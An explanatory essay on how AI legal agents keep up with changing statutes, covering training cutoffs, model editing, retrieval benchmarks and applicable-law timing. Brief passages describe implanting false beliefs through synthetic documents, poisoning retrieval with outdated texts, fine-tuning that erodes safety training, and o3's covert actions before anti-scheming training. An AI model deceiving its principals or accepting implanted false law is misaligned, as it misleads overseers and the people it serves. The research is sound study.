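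After release, the delay again depends on the operator. Anthropic has promised not to retire Claude Fable 5.1 before 1 September 2027, by which time its knowledge will be fourteen months old. In September 2026 Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before, but said it would keep serving the models until further notice. Their knowledge cutoff is January 2025, so an agent that still runs on one of them in December 2026 has legal knowledge almost two years old, even though Google has since released several newer models.

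Operators often have sound reasons to stay with an old model. They have tested their agent on it, and a new one may behave differently or need new software. GPT-6 Astra, for example, does not accept some settings that earlier models did, and operators whose agents use tools have to connect to it through a particular interface. OpenAI recommends that operators building products on its models choose a specific model rather than chat-latest, a name that always points to the latest model in ChatGPT and so updates automatically. An operator who follows that advice knows which model is answering the tenants, and has to decide when to replace it.

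### How quickly legal knowledge goes out of date

Xu and colleagues observe that statutes change more slowly than most other knowledge, which is one reason training them into a model can look attractive. Simple arithmetic shows why this slow change is less reassuring than it sounds.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each provision an agent relies on has a constant chance of changing, at a rate of 4 percent a year. The chance that a provision remains unchanged for *t* years is then exp(−0.04*t*). If the agent relies on 50 provisions that change independently, the chance that all of them remain unchanged is exp(−0.04*t*) to the 50th power, or exp(−2*t*), so the chance that at least one has changed is 1 − exp(−2*t*).

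| Time since the cutoff | A given provision has changed | At least one of 50 has changed | Average number changed out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2% | 63% | 1.0 |
| 9 months | 3% | 78% | 1.5 |
| 21 months | 7% | 97% | 3.4 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge is six months old on the day of its release. If an operator adopts the model three months later and keeps it for a year, that knowledge will be nine months old at the start and 21 months old at the end. On these assumptions, the chance that at least one of the 50 provisions has changed reaches one half when the knowledge is about four months old. The knowledge of most of the 2026 models in the earlier table was already at least that old when they were released.

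The calculation wrongly assumes that provisions change independently. The German act of 2024 altered many provisions on the same day, as such acts usually do. If all 50 provisions always changed together, the chance of any change after nine months would be 3 percent rather than 78, but a change would make the agent wrong about all 50. Real law falls between these extremes. The rate of change also varies widely between provisions. Governments adjust tax thresholds almost every year, whereas the signature rule for tenants' objections lasted from 2001 until 2025. The calculation also leaves out changes made by courts.

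An agent with one outdated provision among 50 will make mistakes only in the cases that provision governs, which may be rare. But the agent cannot identify the outdated provision, so a property company that asked about each of the 50 rules would receive 50 equally confident answers.

The same formula applies to supplied rules if *t* is the time since somebody last checked the whole policy against current law. With 50 rules, the chance that at least one is out of date just before a check is 39 percent if the operator checks every three months and 86 percent if the operator checks once a year. A diligent operator can therefore do better than any model in the table, but an operator who wrote a policy in 2023 and never checked it again will do worse than all of them. If that operator upgrades to a model that knows about emailed objections, the operator might still be instructing it to reject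 them.

### Updating a model without replacing it

Developers can correct a model's knowledge in several ways before they build its successor. The most thorough is continued training, in which the developer trains the finished model on recent text. This can teach the model thousands of legal changes at once, along with the commentary that explains them. The main drawback is that the model can lose some of what it learned from older text, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

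Mixing old text with the new can limit the damage. In *TiC-LM* (2025), a team at Apple trained language models on 114 successive snapshots of the web. With a suitable training schedule and a steady share of older text, the updated models predicted unseen web text about as well as models retrained from scratch, and needed 2.6 times less computation. The best share of older text was larger for general web text than for some specialised material. The experiment measured how well the models predicted text, so it does not show whether an updated model would give a tenant the right answer. But it suggests that cost alone need not force developers to wait a year between updates.

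Continued training might also weaken the agent's commitment to obeying the law. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that further training on harmless data could erode the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. Those models are long out of date, and developers now know about the problem. But a developer who updates an agent's legal knowledge must still retest whether the agent refuses illegal orders, which restores some of the delay that the shortcut removed.

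ChronosLex, from 2024, adapts continued training to law by training a model on legal documents in chronological order instead of mixing all the years together. Prior and colleagues explain that models trained on older legal periods did markedly worse at classifying documents from later ones, and that training in order improved performance on later documents when combined with methods that limit forgetting. The tests involved labelling legal texts by topic or outcome, a much narrower job than acting for a landlord.

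LexTempus, a later system, learns new law without overwriting its knowledge of old law, which it can still use for old cases. It leaves the original model unchanged and adds small modules, called adapters, as the law develops. It trains another adapter when statistical measures indicate that new legal text has become harder for it to predict. A separate component selects the adapter or combination of adapters that best fits the period and subject of each question.

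The trigger could, however, miss a change like the German one. The amendment replaced one requirement of form in one section of a code that has more than two thousand. That would hardly change how predictable German legal text is overall, so it would probably not prompt the system to add an adapter, even though it reversed the answer to the tenant's question. Prior and colleagues identify a broader limitation of both systems. They adapt only after new legal texts appear in their training data, so they cannot apply an act passed yesterday.

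Editing a single fact in a model seems better suited to such a small amendment. In 2022 Meng, Bau and colleagues found which of a model's internal numbers mattered most for a particular fact and changed them so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If a developer could do the same for law, it could correct the model's knowledge of section 574b on the day the amendment took effect, without training the model on anything else.

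*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that editing methods succeeded only 38.5 percent of the time under realistic conditions, compared with 96.8 percent in earlier reports. Much of the difference arose because the earlier tests gave the model parts of the correct answer while it was responding. The methods also failed badly after about a thousand successive edits. German federal statutes contained about 52,000 provisions at the start of 2024. At the illustrative rate of change of 4 percent a year, a developer would need about 2,000 edits annually for Germany alone, and would pass a thousand within six months.

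The edit must also change everything that follows from the new rule and nothing else. After learning that an email is enough for an objection, the model should change the advice in the landlord's termination letter, but it should not conclude that an email is enough for the termination itself.

Training on synthetic documents may come closer to this. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared several ways of giving models new beliefs. They tested whether a model used the belief in related questions and held to it when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for facts it had already learned. Direct editing and simple instructions did poorly. Training the model on many generated documents that treated the fact as true often produced a belief that behaved like ordinary knowledge, except when the belief contradicted basic facts about the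 world. A new rule about signatures wouldn't contradict such facts, so the method looks promising for amendments. But the team implanted false facts, so a developer could also use the method to teach an agent a statute that no parliament had passed.

The easiest remedy is to add a notice to the model's standing instructions. In 2025, Anthropic's published instructions for its Claude apps included the winner of the 2024 US presidential election, because the result was too recent for the model to know reliably. A developer could announce important legal changes in the same way, without changing the model itself. But those instructions applied only in Anthropic's own apps, so a company that built its agent directly on the model would have had to write its own.

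Notices also become expensive as they accumulate. Claude Fable 5.2 can take in a million tokens at once, but at $8 per million, a 100,000-token digest of legal changes would add 80 cents to every task, before any discount for reusing the same text. That is affordable for a merger agreement but too expensive for a short reply to a tenant. Notices therefore suit a few rules that affect many tasks. For example, Kolt and colleagues suggest in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that standing instructions could set out how an agent should determine which jurisdiction's law applies.

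Even a notice that gives only the date can help. Since 30 October 2026, operators using OpenAI's Agents API, a service for building and running agents, have been able to turn on an experimental feature, off by default, that periodically gives the model the current time. An agent that has both the date and its own training cutoff can work out how old its legal knowledge is. The date won't reveal the German amendment, but it gives the agent a reason to check the current law before rejecting an email.

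### Learning a policy by heart or reading it

OpenAI has built both kinds of system for its own safety policies. In deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues described in December 2024, the model learns the text of a policy during training. The developer first gives a model the written policy along with a request, and has it reason about how the policy applies before answering. A second model, which can also see the policy, selects the good examples. The developer then removes the policy from these examples and trains on what remains, so that the model learns to recall the relevant rules without seeing them. A further stage of training rewards answers that a judging model with access to the policy rates as compliant.

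The method can teach a policy to a model that already exists. In September 2025 OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research used it to train the model o3 on a short set of principles against deceiving the people it works for. Across 26 tests, the rate at which o3 acted covertly fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. A developer could presumably teach an agent the main provisions of tenancy law in a similar way. The operator could not then delete them. But when parliament amended one of them, the developer would have to generate new examples, train the model on them and test it again. Until then the agent would continue to reason from the old wording.

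By contrast, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from October 2025, is a pair of models that classify text according to a written policy supplied with the text. OpenAI presents it as letting developers apply and revise their own policies. If the property company used it to check the agent's replies to tenants, someone could replace the policy's rule about signatures, and the next reply would be checked against the new rule without any further training.

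This flexibility has drawbacks. The model has to read and reason about the policy every time, so it is slower and uses more computation than a smaller classifier trained for one task. OpenAI has also acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate. gpt-oss-safeguard only labels text, so the company would still need other software to stop a reply that failed the check.

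Training gives the model a general skill of applying whatever policy it is given. In the terms introduced earlier, this is a *de dicto* disposition towards the operator's document, not towards the law. If the company left the old signature rule in the policy, whether through neglect or because it wanted the flats empty, the model would keep marking valid objections as void. An agent committed to the law would need the same ability to read rules as it works, and also a reason to look beyond the copy its operator gave it.

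## How much looking up the law repairs

The agent that answers German tenants' letters can look up section 574b of the Civil Code before it replies, so it doesn't need to remember that an emailed objection is now valid. Retrieval is the usual remedy for stale knowledge, meaning beliefs about the law that were true at the training cutoff but no longer are. It is much quicker than retraining, since somebody only has to update the documents.

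But a lookup corrects a stale belief only if four steps succeed. The agent has to notice that its task raises a legal question, search somewhere that holds the answer, select the right text from what it finds, and let that text override its memory. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the chances that each step succeeds once the earlier ones have, the chance that the agent corrects the belief is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄

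An agent that gets each of the four steps right 90 percent of the time will correct only about 66 percent of its stale beliefs. The overall rate can't be higher than the success rate of the least reliable step, so if the agent notices only half of the occasions when it should check the law, at least half of its stale beliefs will remain even if the database is perfect.

### An experiment with German statutes

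Prior and colleagues measured how well this repair works in practice. Their 312 questions, including the one about the tenant's email, concern changes to German statutes in fields from criminal procedure to building law. To create the questions, they used software that picked a provision at random and paired one of its versions with the previous one. Gemini 3 Pro Preview then judged whether the amendment changed the substance of the law, such as a deadline, an amount or a required form. If so, the model wrote a short case whose answer depended on the change.

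Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed all 697 questions that this process produced. They rejected more than half, mainly because the amendment had changed only the wording, the answer was the same under both versions, the question was really several questions, or the reference answer contained legal errors. Of the 312 they kept, 115 concern amendments that took effect after 1 November 2024, when the knowledge of both models tested on them, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already ended. (The other 197 ask about events before an amendment, which the older version governs.)

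Each model answered in four settings: from memory alone, with its built-in web search available, and with two methods of searching a database of dated statute texts. In both database settings, software extracted the date of the events from the question and hid every version not in force on that day, and the model named the statute it needed. In one, the system retrieved the provisions closest in meaning to the question. In the other, the model chose provisions from the statute's table of contents.

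Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded each answer from 0 to 1 on its outcome, its reasoning, the provisions it relied on and whether it applied the right version of those provisions. A legal expert who regraded 192 answers mostly agreed with these grades (correlation 0.85). The table shows how often answers to the 115 questions earned a perfect score on three of the criteria, and how often the tested model declined to answer.

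| Model and setting | Outcome | Reasoning | Version | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, memory | 40% | 0% | 14% | 0 |
| GPT-5.1, web search | 47% | 3% | 17% | 0 |
| GPT-5.1, database by table of contents | 83% | 46% | 73% | 2 |
| GPT-5.1, database by similarity | 83% | 50% | 75% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, memory | 24% | 0% | 5% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63% | 17% | 56% | 0 |
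| Claude Sonnet 3.7, database by table of contents | 83% | 50% | 71% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, database by similarity | 87% | 51% | 70% | 0 |

GPT-5.1's 40 percent from memory probably doesn't reflect partial knowledge of the new law. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would get about half of those right. A model that correctly applied the old rule would get almost every question wrong, because the reviewers had removed questions with the same answer under both versions. GPT-5.1's reasoning was fully correct on none of the 115 questions, which suggests that it often reached the right outcome by accident.

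Most of the gap between Claude's 24 percent and GPT-5.1's better result comes from refusals. The instructions gave both models a fixed sentence to use when they lacked the information to answer. Claude used it 22 times and GPT-5.1 never did. Excluding refusals, GPT-5.1 gave 69 answers whose outcome was not fully correct and Claude gave 65. Refusing is also a better failure for an agent than answering wrongly, because an agent that refuses can pass the tenant's letter to a person, while one that confidently applies the old rule will reject a valid objection.

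The average scores can be higher than the share of fully correct answers because the grader could give partial credit. When the models answered from memory, the averages for reasoning and version were about 0.2 for GPT-5.1 and 0.1 for Claude. With web search, the averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.67, depending on the model and criterion. With the database, both models averaged between 0.78 and 0.88 on every criterion, although only about half of their answers had fully correct reasoning.

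Web search helped Claude far more than it helped GPT-5.1. It is unclear from the scores alone whether GPT-5.1 failed to search or searched but relied on the wrong pages. Much of the database's advantage came from filtering by date. When Prior and colleagues removed the date filter for a subset of the questions, accuracy fell substantially. The choice between the two ways of finding provisions made no significant difference. However, the test suited the database, because every question gave a date that software could easily extract and every answer lay in the kind of federal statute that the database held.

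### Noticing that there is something to look up

The 312 questions are obviously about law, but a tenant's email may raise a legal issue without mentioning the law. She may write only that she has found no other flat and wants to stay, and the agent has to recognise that this might be a formal objection.

General-purpose chatbots sometimes fail at this first step even when their search tools work. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. When *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the raid hours later, it denied that the raid had happened. *Wired* blamed the model's training cutoff. In CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), the Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed, because ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days later by searching the web. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so ChatGPT probably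 got the first answer wrong because it chose not to search. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* reports that Google's chatbot and Claude got the news right.

Searching takes time and computing power, so chatbots rely on automated systems to decide when it is worthwhile. Perplexity, which also denied the capture, told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and so may have given it fewer resources. This kind of failure is worrying where the law has changed, because a tenant who correctly insists that an email is enough looks mistaken to an agent with stale knowledge.

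Recent models search readily when a question is plainly legal. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions from 500 Thai court cases and gave them a tool for searching the statutes in force at the time of each decision. The tool improved the scores of 27 models. The other six did slightly worse with it, though four of those never used it. All six were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and most were small. The 13 proprietary models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, each averaged at least five searches per case.

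Strong models may still have little reason to look up the law. Claude Fable 5.1, the best performer, scored 7.40 out of 10 from memory and 7.78 with the search tool. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked the 6,157 statute sections it had cited from memory and found that it had invented none. A model that remembers established law this well would gain little from most lookups and might learn to skip them. It would then miss the few cases where the law had changed after its training cutoff.

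An agent that knows its training cutoff could use it to decide when to check its memory of the law. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimated from Grok-4's knowledge of events that its training data ran to late 2024, but the model gave its cutoff as November 2023. That mistake would only cause unnecessary lookups, while a model that placed its cutoff a year too late would skip lookups it needed. Developers can avoid both errors by stating the date in the agent's instructions.

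Software can also trigger the lookup, so that the model doesn't have to decide whether to check the law. The property company could have its system fetch section 574b whenever the agent is about to reject an objection. This would catch changes to rules the company already knows about, but not new bans, which require checks on whole types of action.

Requiring a search also does not guarantee that it will be useful. Prior and colleagues ran web searches for DeepSeek V3.2 before it saw each question and pasted short extracts into the prompt. On questions about an older version of a single provision, fully correct outcomes rose only from 37 to 40 percent.

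### Searching where the law is

An agent can't find a law that is missing from the collection it searches. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark built from German public law exams, almost 39 percent of the distinct provisions cited in the reference solutions are state law. An agent searching only federal law could find at most 54.2 percent of the provisions it needed. Adding 7,008 provisions of Bavarian law to the collection raised that limit to 91.3 percent.

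The property company could make the same mistake. German tenancy law is mostly federal, but the federal cap on rents in new leases applies only in areas that a state government has designated. An agent with a perfect copy of the Civil Code would not know which areas those were.

The open web covers more, but its copies of the law are less reliable. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that web results often cut provisions short or mixed them with commentary. They built an agent, LegalSearch-R1, that could search both the web and a database of 16 major Chinese statutes in all their past versions. Asked to recite an article as it stood in a given year, it scored 97 out of 100 for similarity to the true text. The best agent that relied on web search scored 54, and DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model working from memory, scored 63.

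LegalSearch-R1 also learned to search by date. Fan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning on 3,584 legal questions, more than half of which mentioned a year. They rewarded the model for a correct answer in the required format, but not for putting a date in its searches. They also adjusted the training to give extra weight to decisions the model was uncertain about, such as whether to include a year in a search.

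During training, the number of searches that included a date rose from about 100 to more than 250. In the final tests, the comparison agents used dates in between 97 and 227 searches, while LegalSearch-R1 used them in 502 on one set of tasks and 537 on another. Fan and colleagues attribute the whole difference to training, but their agent also had a database designed to use dates, which probably made including them more rewarding.

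The result is encouraging because it suggests that developers can train an agent to check dates without teaching it the law itself. But the questions usually stated the relevant year, which an agent at work often has to establish. Better searching also did not improve every task. LegalSearch-R1 predicted prison terms correctly only 13 percent of the time, no better than agents that searched only the web.

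Even the strongest current models miss some of the law. In the Thai study, the proprietary models with the search tool cited 69 to 88 percent of the sections the courts had relied on. They also cited many other sections, but this lowered their scores only slightly.

Sometimes the text an agent needs does not yet exist in a usable form. Legislatures often publish amendments as editing instructions, such as an order to replace certain words in section 574b. Somebody then has to produce a consolidated text, the statute's wording with all amendments up to a given date included. Prior and colleagues took their consolidated texts from buzer.de, a private website, because Germany has no authoritative public database of past versions that software can read.

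An agent that reads an amending act on the day it takes effect may have to do this editing itself. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Prior and others in which language models produced exactly the right text for 50 percent of single amendments and 21 percent of chains of amendments. This is a strict standard, since even a misplaced comma counts as a failure. But a mistake in one version will carry over into the next, and if each amendment has an even chance of coming out right, two in a row will both be right only a quarter of the time.

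### Selecting a text that still applies

The web's many old guides to the signature rule can mislead an agent that looks the rule up, as well as one that relies on its training. A search may return both versions of the rule, or only the old one.

A search can make a well-informed agent worse if it returns an outdated document. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official rules or guidance had changed, 100 of them in law. They asked each model questions without any documents, then repeated the ones it had answered correctly with an outdated document in the prompt. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. Its legal samples were too small to give a reliable rate, but four open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families also abandoned many correct answers about law. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports a similar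 effect on general yes-or-no questions, where outdated passages often shifted models with newer knowledge towards older answers.

Putting a date on the document does little to prevent this. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 changes where official sources made clear when the old guidance stopped applying. They gave four models the same old document twice, once with a current date before the change and once with one after it. The answers differed only modestly. But when the prompt also gave the old guidance's end date, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 when the information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

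A statute database should therefore record when each version stopped applying, as well as when it was published or took effect. The old section 574b, for example, would have an end date of 31 December 2024. Prior and colleagues' filter used these dates before any text reached the model, so the model never had to choose between an expired version and a current one.

Ranking newer documents higher is a weaker remedy. Ahmed and colleagues found that, when the dates were accurate, it reduced the rate at which outdated documents overturned correct answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. When the dates were wrong, it could favour the outdated documents.

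An incomplete record of end dates creates its own risk. Shah and colleagues studied models that check whether the documents cited in another model's answer are still in force. They used 48 technical standards for the internet, all since replaced by later ones. The checking models saw summaries of the old and new standards and, in some runs, a line from a record showing whether the old one was still in force. The researchers removed half of the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 old standards as current.

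Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of those 24 errors when it had only the two summaries, but only one when it also had the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to nine, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to nine, and the smaller Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was literally true, did not help. With a warning that the record might be incomplete, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude caught most of the errors that the record had made them miss, but the warning brought back false alarms about standards that were still valid.

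These were technical standards, and a statute database could have different gaps. Still, both studies found that models respond strongly to an explicit statement about whether a text is in force. Such statements are therefore useful, but dangerous if wrong. Developers should at least tell the agent how complete its database is and when it was last updated.

It can also be hard to tell afterwards that an agent chose the wrong version. The number 574b is the same before and after the German amendment, so a correct citation does not prove that the agent read the right text. The harm from this mistake depends on what the amendment changed. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models the wrong version of amended Thai statutes, scores fell by 0.45 points out of ten if the amendment had changed the relevant rule, but did not fall if it had changed only the wording.

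### Letting the text override memory

An agent may find the current law and still reason from the old one. Studies seem at first to disagree about how often this happens. Ahmed and colleagues found that models followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100 percent of trials. But LawShift, a benchmark that tests whether models change their legal judgments when statutes change, found them fragile. According to the summary in *TW-LegalBench* (2026), their reasoning did not reflect newly enacted provisions and relied on outdated concepts from their training data.

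The difference is probably due to how much work the text left to the model. Ahmed and colleagues' documents stated the recommended approach in a single line, so a model could repeat it. With a statute, the model has to interpret the text and apply it to the facts, which gives it more chances to fall back on old assumptions. An agent might read that an objection needs only "text form" and still assume, based on years of older commentary, that the tenant must sign it. This could also explain part of the German results, where models with the database usually reached the right outcome but gave fully correct reasoning only about half the time.

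Newer models seem to apply retrieved law well. When the five best models in the Thai study worked from retrieved law, their scores were within 0.4 points of those they got when the researchers gave them the exact sections the court had relied on. Even with those sections, the proprietary models reached the court's verdict in 72 to 92 percent of their answers, so they still made mistakes in applying the law.

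Some models have had the more basic problem of not believing the present date. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes a test in which Gemini 3, without internet access, accused the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery when he told it the year. It accepted the date and apologised once it could look things up. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a writer who asked the model to edit nonfiction about recent events, which the model treated as a "purely fictional scenario". In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the blogger jefftk (2026) likewise found that Gemini 3 Pro had trouble accepting changes since its training and seemed to treat the present as hypothetical.

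These are anecdotes about a model that Google has since replaced, but Google DeepMind has studied the behaviour systematically. For *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, its interpretability team tested models on 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026, to find out whether "date confusion" came from the stage of training in which a model learns from example responses.

They took a version of Gemini 3 Flash from before that stage and trained it on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. The resulting model showed the confusion when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, but not when the responses came from Olmo's own data. The prompts were the same, so the difference came mainly from the responses.

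The team then looked at the small share of prompts that mentioned dates. Using Gemini's responses for only those prompts was enough to produce the confusion, and replacing only those responses with Olmo's was enough to prevent it. But deleting the prompts altogether had almost no effect on the confusion. A developer who wants an agent to accept that the law has changed since its training may therefore need to show it good responses to recent dates, not just remove the bad ones.

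Disbelief would be particularly harmful in an agent that reads new statutes. If it treats an act dated 2026 as fictional, it may understand the act and still not apply it to a real tenant. The agent needs some scepticism because a principal could invent a statute, but it should be able to resolve its doubts by checking, as Gemini 3 eventually did with the date.

Telling an agent to trust retrieved documents over its memory helps it accept new law, but also makes it more likely to accept old law. Ahmed and colleagues tested such an instruction with outdated documents. Without it, the documents overturned 30 percent of correct answers from a Llama model and 37 percent from a Qwen model. With it, they overturned 66 and 75 percent. The instruction would presumably also make an agent more likely to accept forged law. It is safe only if the earlier steps have already excluded texts that no longer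 apply.

### From answers to actions

Prior and colleagues, Fan and colleagues, and Akarajaradwong and colleagues all graded models' written answers to legal questions. They did not measure whether an agent avoids doing what a new law forbids. An agent might correctly explain, when asked, that emailed objections are valid, but it might still reject one because the company's policy contains the old rule or because nothing in the task prompted it to check.

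The German results are also limited by their age. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 have both had several successors, which would probably do better with the same tools. The Thai study includes current models, but its cases date from 1949 to 2026, so it mostly tests law established before those models were trained. Its high scores from memory do not show how Claude Fable 5.2 would handle a statute passed after its training cutoff.

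Most other legal benchmarks are even less informative about changes in the law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 of them and found that 44 have reference answers that cite statutes at least in part, but only nine fully identify the version of the statute. They concluded that none grades a model on which version it uses. This conclusion seems slightly too harsh on Prior and colleagues, whose fourth criterion does roughly that.

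Researchers could turn the German questions into a test of conduct by giving an agent a batch of tenants' letters to answer, a search tool, and no hint that any rule had changed. In some runs, the company's policy would still contain the old signature rule. The researchers would record whether the agent looked up the law, which version it read, and whether it sent the rejection, so that they could trace a failure to a particular step. The test would also need to include new bans, because an agent that does not check the law would miss them.

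## Why the newest law is not always the law that applies

Suppose two tenants of the German property company objected by email, one on 20 December 2024 and the other on 10 January 2025, and the agent opens both emails in February. It looks up section 574b and finds the new rule, under which an email is enough. But an objection still needed a handwritten signature when the first tenant sent hers, so the old rule is the applicable version, meaning the version that governs that particular act, even though it is no longer the current text.

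### The dates in a rule's life

A legislature passes a rule, a gazette publishes it, the rule enters into force, and it may end through repeal, expiry or a court's decision. De Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, points out that a rule can enter into force on one date and start to apply on another. For the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a database that recorded only the date of entry into force would have listed companies' duties as applying two years too soon.

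A repealed rule can still govern acts from the time when it was in force, as Bae (2026) explains in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*. The latest document may also cover a period that has not begun. The US tax authority issues many of each year's amounts in the preceding autumn, so an agent that picked the newest list in December would use next year's figures. Applying the previous year's law instead of the right year's changed the tax by at least 1 percent on half of the US tax returns in Bae's set.

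An agent planning an act needs to know what the law will be on the day it acts. Suppose the grocer's legislature votes in June to allow wine deliveries from 1 September. An agent that reads in July that the ban "has been repealed" should still refuse to deliver in August. It could schedule a delivery for September if taking the order early is also lawful.

An agent judging a past act needs to know the law in force that day and whether any later change applies retroactively. Decisions about what to do now often depend on such judgments. For example, whether the property company may lawfully treat a tenancy as over in February can depend on whether an email sent in December was valid.

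### New law and old acts

New law normally governs only what happens after it takes effect. Lawyers call this non-retroactivity, and its main justification is that people can obey only rules that exist when they act. The principle is strictest in criminal law. The US Constitution, for example, forbids legislatures from retroactively criminalizing an act or increasing its punishment.

There are exceptions, many of which favour the person the law affects. Under an international treaty on civil and political rights, an offender should benefit if the law later reduces the penalty. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two exceptions in Chinese civil law. A new rule may apply to earlier events if it better protects people's lawful rights, or if the old law had no rule on the point. Courts also commonly apply new rules of procedure to cases already under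 way.

Other situations begin under one law and continue under its replacement. If two Chinese companies signed a contract in 2019 and one failed to deliver in 2022, the Civil Code that took effect in 2021 governs the dispute over delivery, although the contract is older than the Code. An agent that knew only the date of the contract would choose the wrong law.

Liabilities that people have already incurred under a law can survive its repeal. Under the older common law, repealing a criminal statute ended unfinished prosecutions for breaking it. Congress reversed that rule in 1871 with a general savings statute, which preserves penalties under a repealed act unless the repealing act expressly cancels them. If the grocer's state has a similar statute, it can still fine the grocer in October for wine that an agent delivered in August.

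Savings statutes have limits. When the Twenty-first Amendment ended Prohibition in December 1933, prosecutors argued that the 1871 provision allowed them to continue pending cases. The Supreme Court disagreed in *United States v. Chambers* (1934), because Congress could not use a statute to preserve a law that the Constitution no longer authorized.

A legislature can also write a savings clause for a single change. The German act that relaxed the signature rule for tenants also relaxed the form required for long business leases, but it generally kept the old requirement for existing business leases for another year. An agent that began applying the new rule to every business lease on 1 January 2025 would have been wrong about most of them.

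Such clauses are easy to miss because they often sit outside the main text. In Korea, a firm's status as a small or medium enterprise affects its taxes and its access to public contracts. A reform that took effect in 2015 set new size limits, but a clause at the end of the amending instrument let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. Bae wrote a program to determine each firm's status and compared its results with 10,901 annual disclosures by listed companies. Adding the clause to the program raised agreement from 83–86 percent to 89–90 percent.

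The clause still appears in the official Korean text years after it stopped having any effect, so an agent could also make the opposite mistake of applying it to a firm now. Even careful readers disagree about what happened when it ended. On one reading, firms that were still too large lost their status in April 2018. On the other, they kept it for another three years. The two readings differ on 189 of the disclosures, and 130 of those fit the stricter one. Bae treats this as support for the stricter reading but does not consider the question settled.

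Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that just over half cited law that had since been amended or repealed. The share was 67 percent for the Supreme Court. In a 2014 case, a woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court rejected the claim because the law did not list siblings among the heirs. An amendment the following year added them. A model agreed with the court when given the old text but awarded the sister the money when given the new one.

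When models have only current texts, their scores fall further on questions about repealed law than on questions about amended law. The 13 open-weight models in the same study lost 0.79 points out of ten on repealed sections, where they had no provision left to read, and an average of 0.25 on amended ones. A database for agents should therefore keep repealed statutes and mark them as repealed.

### An experiment with China's Civil Code

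China's Civil Code replaced nine statutes on 1 January 2021, including the Contract Law and the Security Law. Courts continued to decide disputes about earlier events for years afterward, and their judgments record which law they applied. Huang and colleagues collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of which cited the old statutes and half the Code.

Nine models received the facts of a case and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and were asked which provisions applied. The models had no search tools. Each run used 100 random cases from each half, and the main results are averages of four runs.

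One of the paper's examples is a court in 2023 ruling on a guarantee from 2016. Suppose a woman guaranteed her brother's loan in 2016, and the contract did not say whether the lender had to pursue him first. Under the Security Law, the lender could go straight to her. The Civil Code reversed that default, so the lender must normally pursue the borrower first. Because the guarantee dates from 2016, the old rule applies and the lender can sue her. The exception for more protective rules does not clearly help her, because the new rule would protect her but harm the lender.

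To score an answer, Huang and colleagues compared the provisions the model chose with those the court had cited:

score = (provisions for which the model and the court chose the same version) ÷ (provisions that either of them chose)

If the court cited the old rules on guarantees and loan repayment, and the model cited the Code's rule on guarantees, the old rule on repayment and an irrelevant rule on interest, the score is one third. Between them they cited three provisions, counting the two versions of the guarantee rule as one, and they agreed on the version only for repayment. The percentages below are averages of such scores, not the share of cases a model got entirely right.

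| Model, with reasoning on | Cases under the Code | Cases under old law | Old law, with a reminder about timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 24% | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 15% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 14% | 47% |
| LegalOne-8B | 80% | 9% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75% | 9% | 39% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79% | 8% | 34% |
| Qwen3-80B | 80% | 3% | 39% |
| Qwen3-30B | 77% | 2% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 1% | 11% |

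Every model scored above 70 percent on cases governed by the Code and below 25 percent on cases governed by the old law. Huang and colleagues weighted the errors so that each case counted equally, however many provisions it involved. They found that applying the Code to an old-law case accounted for 69 to 94 percent of errors, depending on the model, while the reverse mistake never accounted for more than 14 percent.

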